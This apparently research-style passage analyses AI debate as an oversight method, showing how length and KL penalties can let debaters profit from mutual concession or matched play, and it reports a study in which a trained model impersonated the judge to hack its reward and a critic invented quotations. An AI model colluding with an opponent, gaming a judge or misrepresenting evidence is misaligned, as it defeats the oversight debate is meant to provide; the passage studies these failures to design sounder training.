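If such fixed-penalty policies are available, the total is separable only if no policy of A's incurs a larger penalty in response to one statement than to another. Almost any useful debater would violate this condition. The argument does not depend on the penalty being for words, so it applies to any penalty charged turn by turn, including those for searches, tool calls and hidden reasoning.

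### The concession game

A length penalty that depends on both debaters gives them a shared reason to keep the debate short, and the easiest way to do that is to concede. The original protocol by Irving and colleagues already allows this, since a debate ends when a debater does not believe another statement would change the judge's mind and resigns. A debater gains nothing by resigning early if only the verdict matters, but under a length penalty, resigning early reduces the penalty by shortening the debate.

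Suppose each debater either contests or concedes. If only one concedes, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both concede, each gets 0. If both contest, they are equally likely to win, and the length penalty subtracts c from each debater's reward.

| | Contest | Concede |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | −c, −c | 1, −1 |
| Concede | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

When c < 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma like the search game, and contesting is better whatever the opponent does. A debater loses at least 1 − c each time it concedes, so if its average regret is ε, it concedes in at most ε/(1 − c) of debates. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 2% of debates at c = 0.5 and 10% at c = 0.9.

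When c > 1, a debater whose opponent contests does better to concede. Suppose both debaters see a coin toss that decides which of them concedes. Each gets 1 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0. A debater that committed to always contesting would average (1 − c)/2, which is negative, and one that committed to always conceding would average −1/2. Neither commitment improves on 0, so the arrangement is a CCE. If the debaters instead randomize independently, the mixed equilibrium has each contesting with probability 1/c and averaging −1/c.

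At c = 2, each debater gets 0 under the coin and −0.5 under the mixed equilibrium. Each debater's regret under the coin is −0.5, and the negative sum of these regrets shows that the debaters have a common interest. The coin also decides every debate, so the winner no longer depends on the truth.

This arrangement is harder to remove than the matched play in the three-line game. When the coin tells a debater to concede, its opponent will contest, so switching to contesting would lower the debater's reward from −1 to −c. The coin is therefore a full correlated equilibrium, so low swap regret does not rule it out.

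The coin could be anything both debaters see, such as a detail in the question. They may not need one, since it is also a Nash equilibrium for the first speaker always to contest and the second always to concede. Learning can lead to this equilibrium without any signal. Contesting beats conceding only when the opponent contests less than 1/c of the time. If A happens to contest slightly more often than that, B does better by conceding more, which makes contesting more attractive for A.

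Now suppose one debater defends a true answer and wins 70% of contested debates. Its expected verdict when both contest is 0.4, and its opponent's is −0.4. Against an opponent that contests, the dishonest debater concedes once c exceeds 0.6, but the honest one keeps contesting until c reaches 1.4. A charge between those values can therefore help, because the honest debater always contests, the dishonest one concedes, and the true answer wins every time. Above 1.4, the coin is again a CCE, and the true answer wins half the time. The mixed equilibrium is worse at c = 2: the dishonest debater contests 62.5% of the time and the honest one about 42%, and the true answer wins about 45% of debates, counting ties as half.

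The number of words needed to reach the threshold depends on the reward scale. Many developers give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which halves the gap between winning and losing, so c = 1 corresponds to a penalty of 0.5. At 0.001 per word, an evenly matched debater reaches that penalty after 500 words. If each debater is penalized for both sides' words, each reaches it after writing 250. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) reports a related problem in ordinary training, where the penalty can dominate the reward once responses pass a certain length, and accuracy then drifts downward.

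### Limits instead of charges

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a soft length penalty, used in the training method DAPO, that starts only above a set length and then rises. In a debate with replies, such a penalty is generally not separable, because an opponent can provoke a debater into exceeding that length. But a debater can always avoid the penalty by keeping its speeches short, and this is enough to preserve much of the collapse theorem.

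Let x and y be the debaters' average strategies, V the first debater's average verdict payoff, and P₁ and P₂ the two debaters' average penalties. Suppose their joint play is an ε-CCE.

1. Let a′ be any policy that never exceeds the limit. By committing to it, the first debater gets v(a′,y) instead of V − P₁, so v(a′,y) − V + P₁ ≤ ε.
2. Let b′ be a policy of the second debater that never exceeds the limit. In the same way, V − v(x,b′) + P₂ ≤ ε.
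3. Adding the two gives v(a′,y) − v(x,b′) ≤ 2ε − P₁ − P₂, which is at most 2ε.

No pair of policies that stays within the word limit can exploit the average strategies by more than the theorem allows for a pure verdict game. This bound offers no protection when every word is penalised, because only silence avoids the penalty. It is useful when the limit is long enough to make the case. If a proper defence takes 200 words and the limit is 50, contesting incurs the penalty and the debaters are back in the concession game.

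A hard cutoff removes long speeches from the set of allowed strategies. The verdict is still the only reward, so the collapse theorem applies in full to the shorter game. Khan and colleagues allowed 150 words per argument over three rounds, or 900 words across both debaters, and enforced the limit by rejecting or truncating longer arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also set a limit of 150 words per turn, but only in the prompt, which a model can ignore.

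Some length limits work as penalties, even though they look like cutoffs. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of −1 to an answer over the maximum length, compared with 0 for a wrong answer. If a developer applied this penalty to one debater and left the other's reward unchanged, the sum of their rewards would vary. Declaring the opponent the winner when a debater exceeds the limit would keep the sum constant.

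| Design | One simultaneous speech | Debate with replies | When mutual concession can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on own words | Separable | Not separable | When arguing costs more than half the gap between winning and losing |
| Charge on the whole transcript | Separable if the charge is per word | Not separable | At half that charge per word |
| Soft penalty on own words above a limit | Separable | Not separable, but avoidable | Only if the limit is too tight to argue the case |
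| Hard cutoff | Constant sum | Constant sum | Never |

A cutoff can do harm even in a constant-sum debate. In the toy debate about two premises, the second debater had room to support only one of them, so the first won half the time. If the second had room to support both, the first would never win. A limit can thus make a sound case win only half the time, or protect a false claim that takes many words to refute. Human judges may also want more text than a cutoff allows. Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, and 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. A cutoff also gives debaters no reason to use fewer words than the limit, so a developer who mainly wants to save tokens may still prefer a penalty for length.

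### Training with word limits

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a large test of debate training with word limits. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

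One debater, Alice, solves a competition-style math problem. The other, Bob, writes a critique of her solution. In a longer version, Alice then writes a rebuttal. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles with different prompts. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether Alice's final answer is correct, and it does not change during training. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

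The judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward r is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. They did not limit Alice's first solution or either debater's hidden reasoning. A debater that exceeded the limit received a penalty proportional to the excess. If its hidden reasoning was badly formatted, a reward of −1 replaced all its other rewards. A solution without a properly marked final answer also received a negative reward.

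In the baseline, Alice trained alone against the same judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts tracked the correct answers about as well late in training as early on, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

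That peak was 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. A developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot rely on stopping training at that point.

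The debate result pools four runs, one for each of the three word limits and one with a different prompt for Bob. Accuracy was similar across the limits, so the study doesn't show which is best, but it gives strong evidence that some limit was necessary. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. In the team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy then collapsed.

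Bob could win with long critiques without Alice's help because the judge preferred length. The game was constant-sum, so Alice lost whatever Bob gained, and low-regret training should find a winning strategy like this. The word limit helped by changing which arguments won, and it could do so while the debaters' interests remained opposed.

Bob remained dishonest under the word limit. With 150 words he used bold text and emphatic language, and he sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and restricting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Allowing Alice a rebuttal made this judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched that of debate without a rebuttal under the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues also warn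 that a word limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

### The penalties beside the verdict

The two verdict rewards always sum to 1. Neither of the other terms is separable.

Bob reads Alice's solution before he writes, so how far he exceeds the word limit can depend on what she wrote. The same is true of Alice's rebuttal. Debaters are penalized only for each word over the limit. At 0.01 per word, running 13 words over would lose a debater 0.13, slightly more than the 0.125 that each of the judge's eight votes is worth.

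The format penalty is much larger. A debater who would have received r receives −1 instead, losing 1 + r, which is one to two times the full range of the verdict. This loss depends on both debaters because r does. Suppose Alice would win 80% of the votes against a weak critique and 40% against a strong one. If her format fails and Bob still receives 1 − r, the total reward falls from 1 to −0.8 in the first case and to −0.4 in the second, so the crossed difference is 0.4.

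A term this large would make the general perturbation bound useless. But a debater can avoid both penalties, whatever its opponent does, by formatting its reasoning correctly and staying within the limit, so the argument for soft penalties applies to both. That argument guarantees only that, if training has low regret, policies that follow these rules cannot exploit the debaters' average play by much.

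Kenton and colleagues offer some evidence on that last condition. They paired each version of Alice and Bob with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. They found no clear improvement in Alice after about 40% of training or in Bob after about 25%, and no clear cycling. These comparisons suggest that training had settled, but they don't rule out a very different policy that would have done better.

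### Concessions during training

Kenton and colleagues saw only Bob concede. He did so often early in training and rarely by the end. His default prompt told him to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, which probably explains the early concessions. The reward eventually overrode the prompt, and he attacked Alice's solutions just as he did when prompted for the strongest evidence against her.

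The concession game predicts this result when arguing carries little penalty. Bob could write a critique within the limit without penalty, so conceding gained him nothing and lost him votes. But this is a weak test of mutual concession because Alice had no comparable way to give in. She always had to submit a solution, and the judge ruled on that solution even if she later wrote a rebuttal. The closest thing to a joint concession was a draw, which some preliminary runs allowed. Those runs did no better than training Alice alone, but Kenton and colleagues report only their performance, not how often the debaters settled for a draw. The study also didn't measure whether debaters traded wins.

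Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and aim to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". In the concession game, whether training can do this depends on the size of the penalty c. If both debaters always contest and c is below 1, a debater that starts to concede loses 1 − c each time, and training pushes it back towards contesting. If c is above 1, each concession raises its reward by c − 1, so even small training steps move it away from honest argument.

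## KL penalties for drifting from a reference model

A KL penalty lowers a model's reward as its outputs move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. As with a length penalty, each debater is penalized for its own statements, and whether the two debaters gain a common interest depends on whether one can change the other's penalty.

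### What the penalty measures

Suppose a debater makes statement z with probability a(z), and the reference model makes it with probability ref(z). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(a‖ref) = Σ a(z) log[a(z)/ref(z)],

summed over all statements z. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the debater favours statements that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty is β times this divergence. For example, if the reference model answers truthfully 10% of the time, a debater that always answers truthfully has a divergence of at least log 10 ≈ 2.3. At β = 0.1 it pays 0.23.

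The usual reason for the penalty is that learned reward signals are reliable only on familiar text. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses it when the model that predicts human preferences is more accurate on responses like the reference model's, or when developers want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that human labellers make mistakes when they are short of time or attention. A debate judge has similar weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, Alice raised her reward by impersonating the judge, which a reference model would probably do very rarely.

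The penalty is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing self-play methods for language models don't explicitly include one. Adding one to such a method raised its win rate on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, adjusted for response length, from 28.5% to 35.4% with a Mistral-7B model and from 50.5% to 51.8% with Gemma-2B. Guan and Hou (2026) also used a KL penalty when training a prover for debate.

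### One speech each

Suppose each debater gives one speech without seeing the other's. Let D₁(a) be the divergence of the first debater's policy a from its reference model, and D₂(b) the same for the second. The rewards are

v(a,b) − βD₁(a) and −v(a,b) − βD₂(b).

Neither debater can affect the other's penalty, so the total shaping is separable. The equivalent zero-sum game gives the first debater

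w(a,b) = v(a,b) − βD₁(a) + βD₂(b),

and the second the negative of it.

Munos and colleagues use this payoff for ordinary RLHF. Two policies each answer a prompt, a preference model estimates which answer people would prefer, and the goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Their training rule for neural networks subtracts only the model's own divergence, because the opponent's divergence does not depend on the weights being trained.

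### Why only one equilibrium remains

In the three-line game of precedent, statistics and mechanism, two debaters could always choose the same line as each other without regret. A KL penalty removes such arrangements when each debater speaks once, because a mixture of policies diverges less from the reference model than its component policies do on average.

Let μ be a joint distribution over pairs of policies, such as the pairs used in successive rounds of training. Let ā and b̄ be the two debaters' average policies, and let V be the first debater's expected verdict payoff under μ.

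1. If the first debater commits to ā, it faces only the second debater's average policy, so its verdict payoff changes from V to v(ā,b̄). Its expected penalty falls by β(E[D₁(a)] − D₁(ā)).
2. If the second debater commits to b̄, its verdict payoff changes from −V to −v(ā,b̄), and its penalty falls by β(E[D₂(b)] − D₂(b̄)).
3. Adding the two gains cancels the verdict terms and leaves only the savings in penalties.
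4. For KL divergence, E[D₁(a)] − D₁(ā) equals E[KL(a‖ā)], the average divergence of the first debater's policies from their own mean. The same holds for the second.

A debater's regret is at least its gain from this particular switch, so

sum of regrets ≥ β(E[KL(a‖ā)] + E[KL(b‖b̄)]).

In an exact CCE, neither debater can gain by committing to a fixed policy, so the right-hand side must be zero. Each debater then uses a single policy, so there is no correlation between their choices.

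The game also cannot have two such equilibria. If it did, a coin toss between them would be a CCE too, because any fixed deviation would gain the average of what it gains in each equilibrium, and neither gain is positive. But at least one debater's policy would then vary with the toss, which an exact CCE does not allow. Munos and colleagues prove that the regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, so that equilibrium is also its only CCE.

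The inequality shows that correlation carries a penalty. Suppose the reference model chooses each of the three lines equally often and β is 0.05. Debaters who always match each use a single line in any given debate, so each incurs a penalty of 0.05 × log 3 ≈ 0.055 per debate. Either could avoid this penalty by choosing lines uniformly at random, without expecting a worse verdict, so each now has a regret of 0.055.

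The penalty raises the regret of cycling in the same way. The nine-round cycle in the checking game had zero regret without a penalty, but at β = 0.1 the two regrets sum to at least 0.127, whatever the reference models are. So when regret is low under the penalty, most of the policies used in training are close to their average, which makes it safer to deploy a single version.

These results assume that the KL penalty applies to the policy each debater uses in each round. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead defines a regularized CCE by penalizing the divergence of each player's marginal. Matched play across the three lines has uniform marginals, so under that definition it would incur no penalty and remain an equilibrium. Ordinary training compares the current policy with the reference model on each sampled response,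 so it does penalize matching.

### The price in honesty

The equilibrium that remains is not the one the verdict alone would produce. In the answer game, a true answer earns m more than a false one whatever the opponent says. If the reference model is truthful with probability p₀, a debater chooses its own rate of truth p to maximize

pm − β[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

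m = β[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))],

and therefore

odds of truth = reference odds × exp(m/β).

If the reference model answers falsely 90% of the time, the reference odds of a true answer are 1 to 9. The table gives the resulting rate of true answers.

| β | Honesty margin m = 0.2 | Honesty margin m = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 23% |

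At m = 0.2 and β = 0.1, both debaters answer falsely more than half the time, even though true answers win more often. An opponent that always told the truth would beat either of them in 61% of debates. The debaters are already at the equilibrium, so they are not colluding and more training would not help. At m = 0.02, β would have to fall to about 0.004 before 95% of answers were true.

Imperfect training can lower these rates further. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) uses the fact that a policy's regret, meaning its shortfall from its best response, is β times its divergence from that response. At m = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the best response is truthful 86% of the time, but a debater with an average regret of 0.01 could be truthful only 60% of the time.

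The same formula holds for whole sets of responses. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) write each response's log-probability at equilibrium as its log-probability under the reference model plus its expected payoff divided by β, up to a constant. A response can therefore be rare either because it loses or because the reference model seldom produces it. Suppose the reference model raises a certain objection once in 100,000 debates, and raising it would increase the debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. At β = 0.05, the debater raises it in about 18% of debates, and at β = 0.1 in about 0.15%.

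The KL penalty depends on how specific the required change is. A debater that becomes truthful can keep the reference model's usual wording for true answers, so it is penalized only for the change in how often it tells the truth. If only one unusual argument exposes a flaw, the penalty for making it reflects how improbable that exact argument is under the reference model.

The penalty can also keep a debater honest. If the judge shares a misconception and m is −0.2, a debater whose reference model is truthful 90% of the time will be truthful 55% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 14% at β = 0.05. Without a penalty, it would always answer falsely. So a strong penalty helps when the reference model is truthful more often than a debater trained only on the judge's verdicts would be, and hurts when it is truthful less often.

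### Debates with several turns

In a multi-turn conversation, the penalty depends on the contexts in which a model has to speak. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, prove that the divergence between two policies over a whole conversation is the expected sum of their divergences at the turns they reach. In their setting, each policy holds a separate conversation with an environment, such as a teacher talking to a simulated student, and a preference model then compares the two finished conversations. Neither policy can change the contexts the other meets, so the penalties remain separable.

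Because the debaters share one transcript, one debater's statement can lead the other into a context where a good reply is unlikely under the reference model, which raises the other's penalty. As with length penalties, the total penalty is generally not separable, so the proof of a single CCE no longer applies.

Adding a second turn to the three-line game shows how both debaters can gain by staying close to the reference model. As before, they choose their opening lines simultaneously, the reference model chooses each line equally often, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The debater with the stronger line now wins only if it raises a decisive objection in the second turn, which the reference model does 1% of the time in that context. Otherwise the debate is a tie. At β = 0.05, raising the objection every time incurs a KL penalty of 0.05 × log 100 ≈ 0.23, which is much smaller than the value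 of a win.

If both debaters choose their openings independently and at random, each wins a third of debates, loses a third and ties the rest. A debater gets 0.77 for a win and −1 for a loss, so each averages about −0.077.

Suppose instead that training moves both debaters through the three lines in step, so that their openings always match. Every debate is a tie, and each debater loses only the 0.055 KL penalty for its predictable opening. Each would still raise the decisive objection if the lines differed, but they never do, so the judge never hears it. A debater that switched to any fixed policy would average at most −0.077, so this is a CCE, and it gives both debaters about 0.02 more than independent play.

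Reducing β to 0.01 would not remove this equilibrium, because the penalties for matching and for objecting are both proportional to β. Debaters do better by matching whenever the reference model raises the objection less than once in 27 times. A smaller β does reduce the debaters' gain from the equilibrium, so other imperfections in training are more likely to disrupt it. Low swap regret would also eliminate it, because a debater that could tell which line its opponent was about to use would choose the line that beats it.

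In any debate, a debater can avoid the penalty by speaking exactly as the reference model would, whatever its opponent does. So if its regret is at most ε, its average reward is at least what the reference model would have received against the same opponents, minus ε. This guarantee is weak when the reference model debates badly.

### Crediting the opponent's divergence

The repair is to pay each debater whatever its opponent is charged. Suppose the first debater makes statement z after transcript h. Its reward changes by

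−β log[a(z|h)/ref(z|h)],

and the second debater's reward changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. When the second debater speaks, the roles are reversed. The two changes cancel at every turn, so the rewards still sum to zero whatever contexts the debaters create. For any pair of policies, the expected total for the first debater is its verdict payoff, minus β times its own divergence, plus β times its opponent's.

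This transformation comes from regularized Nash dynamics, which Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) introduced in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues used it to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the types of their opponent's pieces (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DeepNash learned entirely by self-play, won 84% of 50 ranked matches against strong human players, and reached third place on the Gravon games platform.

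In the two-turn example, the credit removes the reason to match. Debaters who always match each incur a penalty of 0.055 and receive a credit of 0.055, for a total of zero. A debater that switches to random openings no longer incurs the penalty but still receives the 0.055 credit for its opponent's penalty. Its other gains and losses cancel on average, so it does better by switching.

The credit also gives each debater a reason to make its opponent drift. Suppose the reference model would produce B's refutation 10% of the time after a plain argument and 0.1% of the time after an obscure one. At β = 0.05, when B refutes the argument, A's reward is 0.23 higher if the argument was obscure than if it was plain. The collapse theorem still applies, but the game it applies to now rewards obscure arguments.

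Perolat and colleagues' 2020 paper also gives a fix without this side effect. It divides a player's penalty at each point in the game by the probability that the other player's choices, and any chance events, lead there. A context that the opponent makes half as likely then carries twice the penalty, so the expected penalty depends only on the player's own policy and the total is separable again. But if an opponent makes a particular statement once in 1,000 debates, the penalty on the reply to it is multiplied by 1,000. In a debate over long texts, almost every transcript is extremely improbable, so the sampled rewards would be far too noisy to use. Perolat and colleagues note that crediting the opponent's divergence is better suited to methods that learn from samples.

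### Moving the reference model

Regularized Nash dynamics also deals with the shifted equilibrium. It has three steps:

1. Add the penalties and credits, using the current reference policy.
2. Train until play settles at the equilibrium of this modified game.
3. Make that equilibrium the new reference policy, and repeat.

In the answer game, each repetition multiplies the odds of a truthful answer by exp(m/β). If the initial reference model is truthful 10% of the time, m = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the share of truthful answers rises to 45% after one repetition, then to 86%, 98% and 99.7%. For a version that uses the reweighted penalty, Perolat and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium gives each action positive probability. They conjecture that this condition is unnecessary.

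Moving the reference gives up one purpose of the penalty, because after a few repetitions the penalty no longer keeps the debater near the original model. If m is −0.2, each repetition makes false answers more common by the same factor. A developer who moves the reference therefore needs to trust the judge on text that the original model would rarely have produced.

### What the convergence results cover

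With a KL penalty, the latest policy can converge to the equilibrium, not just the average of the policies over training. Munos and colleagues prove this for Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the model competes against a blend of its current policy and the reference model, so the developer does not need to store earlier versions. After T steps, the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.05, guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 320,000 steps, even with exact preferences and full control over every response's probability. A weaker penalty (smaller β) moves the equilibrium less but requires more steps for the same guarantee.

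Neural networks do not allow that control, because changing one response's probability changes others. Tiapkin and colleagues study this case for an objective that is zero-sum by construction. Their simplest self-play method converges if the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply policies change with the network's weights. Adding a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the model, removes that condition. The guarantee still requires a training objective on which gradient steps cannot stall far from a best response, and nobody has shown that this holds for large language models.

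Tang and colleagues also use a zero-sum objective. Their proof covers KL divergence and other measures of distance. It concerns single responses and assumes that training carries out the intended policy updates.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers games with several steps. Its objective subtracts one player's KL divergence at each step and adds the other's, so it is also zero-sum. The method learns from a fixed set of n recorded games. If the records cover enough of the ways each player could deviate, the exploitability gap shrinks roughly as 1/n, compared with the usual 1/√n. A practical version uses T rounds of self-play, which adds an error that shrinks as 1/√T. The paper describes the second player as maximizing its own reward minus its own KL penalty, which is accurate for a single step with later values held fixed.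 Over a whole game, the second player can also gain by steering the first into contexts where the first player's KL penalty is large.

In Chen and Zhang's other result, each player has its own payoff and is penalized only for its own divergence, so the objective need not be zero-sum. The Nash equilibrium can again be learned at a rate of about 1/n, but only with an oracle that computes equilibria, a task with no known efficient algorithm in general. Their practical algorithm reaches only a CCE, at a rate of about 1/√n. They analyze games with one simultaneous move and leave games with several steps to future work.

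Horwitz and colleagues study players who care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average, for example to avoid rare disasters. This generally breaks the zero-sum structure. They prove that if the KL penalty is strong enough to outweigh the distortion from risk, the game still has a single equilibrium and learning converges to it quickly.

None of these guarantees covers the most obvious way to add a KL penalty to a debate with replies, which is to penalize each debater for its own tokens without changing the opponent's reward. Munos and colleagues could train with only the model's own divergence because their two policies answered separately. When debaters share a transcript, doing this means the game is no longer zero-sum, because the opponent isn't credited with the debater's penalty.

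## One set of weights playing both sides

Debate training often uses one network for both debaters. A prompt specifies which debater the network plays, and every update changes both. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, Alice and Bob, this way. Irving and colleagues compared debate to using a second copy of AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, to find the countermove to the first copy's move.

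The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual justification for sharing weights. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players can use the same policy, so a developer can treat the opponent as part of the environment and train a single agent. The survey also warns that self-play can cycle when players have hidden information or their rewards don't sum to zero, and that the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

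Sharing weights affects three things that are easy to confuse: what an update rewards, how closely the two debaters' choices match, and how training scales each side's reward.

### Own rewards and added rewards

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) compares a debater's reward with what it would get by changing its play while its opponent's stays the same. A network in both seats cannot change one side alone, but its training rule can still make this comparison. Let u₁(θ₁,θ₂) and u₂(θ₁,θ₂) be the rewards if the seats had separate weights θ₁ and θ₂. Training each seat on its own reward moves the shared weights in the direction

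∇₁u₁ + ∇₂u₂,

where ∇₁ is the effect of changing only the first seat's weights and ∇₂ the effect of changing only the second's. Each term treats the opponent as fixed. In practice, the update makes each speech more or less likely according to the reward of the debater that made it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, use this rule to train language models on two-player games. Tiapkin and colleagues likewise describe a self-play update as one gradient step towards the best response to a given opponent.

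A developer could instead add the two rewards and train every speech on the total. The direction is then

∇₁(u₁ + u₂) + ∇₂(u₁ + u₂).

The verdict cancels when the two sides' rewards are added, so the network can learn only from the shaping terms s₁ + s₂. Pure debate has no shaping terms, so the total reward is always zero and the network has nothing to learn from.

In the concession game, suppose both debaters contest with probability p, and each loses c when both contest. A debater gains 1 − cp by contesting instead of conceding. If c is below 1, this gain is positive, so training each debater on its own reward leads both to contest every time. The total reward, however, is −2cp², which is highest when nobody contests. Training on the total therefore teaches both debaters to concede, even if c is only 0.01. The earlier bound on the harm from small shaping terms does not apply here, because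 it assumes that each debater has low regret on its own reward, and each has a regret of 1 when both always concede.

Developers could add the two seats' rewards together by accident. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves that when one policy plays itself in a symmetric game, both seats have the same expected reward. Training both seats' speeches on the first seat's reward is then equivalent, on average, to training them on half the total. If the roles differ, as with Alice and Bob, training every speech on Alice's reward would teach Bob to lose. Choosing between saved versions by their average self-play reward also favors a higher total. The verdicts cancel out in that average, so in the concession game the version that concedes most often looks best.

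Training each seat on its own reward has better theoretical support. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that, in games where two responses compete for a judge's preference, a single no-regret learner can find a minimax strategy by playing against its own current strategy. A second copy would be redundant because it would face the same losses and make the same updates. A debate with distinct roles also becomes symmetric if each policy covers both roles and the developer assigns the roles at random. Sharing weights therefore doesn't invalidate the collapse theorem, although the theorem still requires low regret.

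Sharing weights can also prevent the debaters from learning different strategies. Horwitz and colleagues model symmetric self-play as a constraint that keeps the two strategies equal. In the concession game with c = 2, two separate learners can drift until one always contests and the other always concedes. A shared policy whose input doesn't identify its role instead settles on contesting half the time. If the prompt names the role, the network can learn a different strategy for each role, and the same drift is possible again.

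### A theorem about GRPO

In some implementations the learning signal cancels exactly. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove this for GRPO. Their model reads the payoff table of a zero-sum game and writes a single output containing a strategy for each player. The theorem makes three assumptions:

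- One shared policy produces a group of G outputs.
- Output k receives a reward r_k as the row player and −r_k as the column player.
- All 2G rewards belong to the same normalization group.

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The proof has four steps:

1. The rewards come in pairs r_k and −r_k, so their mean is exactly zero.
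2. Their standard deviation is σ = √((1/G) Σ r_k²). If σ is zero, every reward is zero and there is no signal.
3. Otherwise, output k has an advantage of r_k/σ as the row player and −r_k/σ as the column player.
4. Both advantages multiply the same gradient, that of the log-probability of output k, so they cancel.

For example, if two outputs earn 0.6 and −0.2 as the row player, the group's rewards are 0.6, −0.2, −0.6 and 0.2. The first output has advantages of about 1.34 and −1.34, which cancel, so the update makes it neither more nor less likely. This happens in every batch, not just on average.

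The result does not cover KL penalties, which can still pull the model towards its reference. Nie and colleagues also exclude separate policy copies and asymmetric normalization groups. However, normalizing the row and column rewards separately would not by itself restore the signal. If the row rewards have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, the column rewards have mean −r̄ and the same standard deviation, so the two advantages are (r_k − r̄)/σ and −(r_k − r̄)/σ, which still cancel.

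The signal disappears because the same text receives both rewards, and they cancel. In a debate, each side writes its own speeches, so making A's winning speech more likely does not cancel making B's losing speech less likely. The theorem therefore does not apply to ordinary self-play, but it would apply if a developer treated the whole transcript as one output and gave it both debaters' rewards.

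Nie and colleagues instead rewarded each output for having a small exploitability gap. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on games with two or three actions per player, then tested it on games with five. The share of games in which at least one of four attempts came close to equilibrium rose from 2% to an average of 37% across training runs, which ranged from 14% to 58%. Supervised training on solved games reached 61%. The gap is easy to calculate from a small payoff table, but a debate developer can only estimate it by searching for better opponents.

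### Identical learners

Copies can also make the same choices. In the three-line game, statistics beats precedent, mechanism beats statistics and precedent beats mechanism. Suppose two identical learners both start with precedent. After that, each plays the line that would have earned the most against its opponent's past choices, as in fictitious play. If two lines tie, each learner picks whichever of those lines beats the other. The table shows the total each line would have earned by the end of each round.

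| Round | Both play | Precedent | Statistics | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precedent | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | Statistics | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Statistics | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Mechanism | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Mechanism | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | Mechanism | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 7 | Precedent | 1 | −1 | 0 |

From round 4 on, the learners keep cycling through three rounds of mechanism, three of precedent and three of statistics. They always match, so every debate is a tie. Training alone has produced the matched equilibrium described earlier.

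The learners' average strategies still approach the minimax strategy. Each learner earns zero, and the highest total in the table never exceeds 1, so after T rounds each learner's average regret is 1/T. The exploitability gap of their average strategies is therefore 2/T, and each line's share of play approaches one third. But the current policy in any round is a single line, so an opponent who knew the rule could beat it every time.

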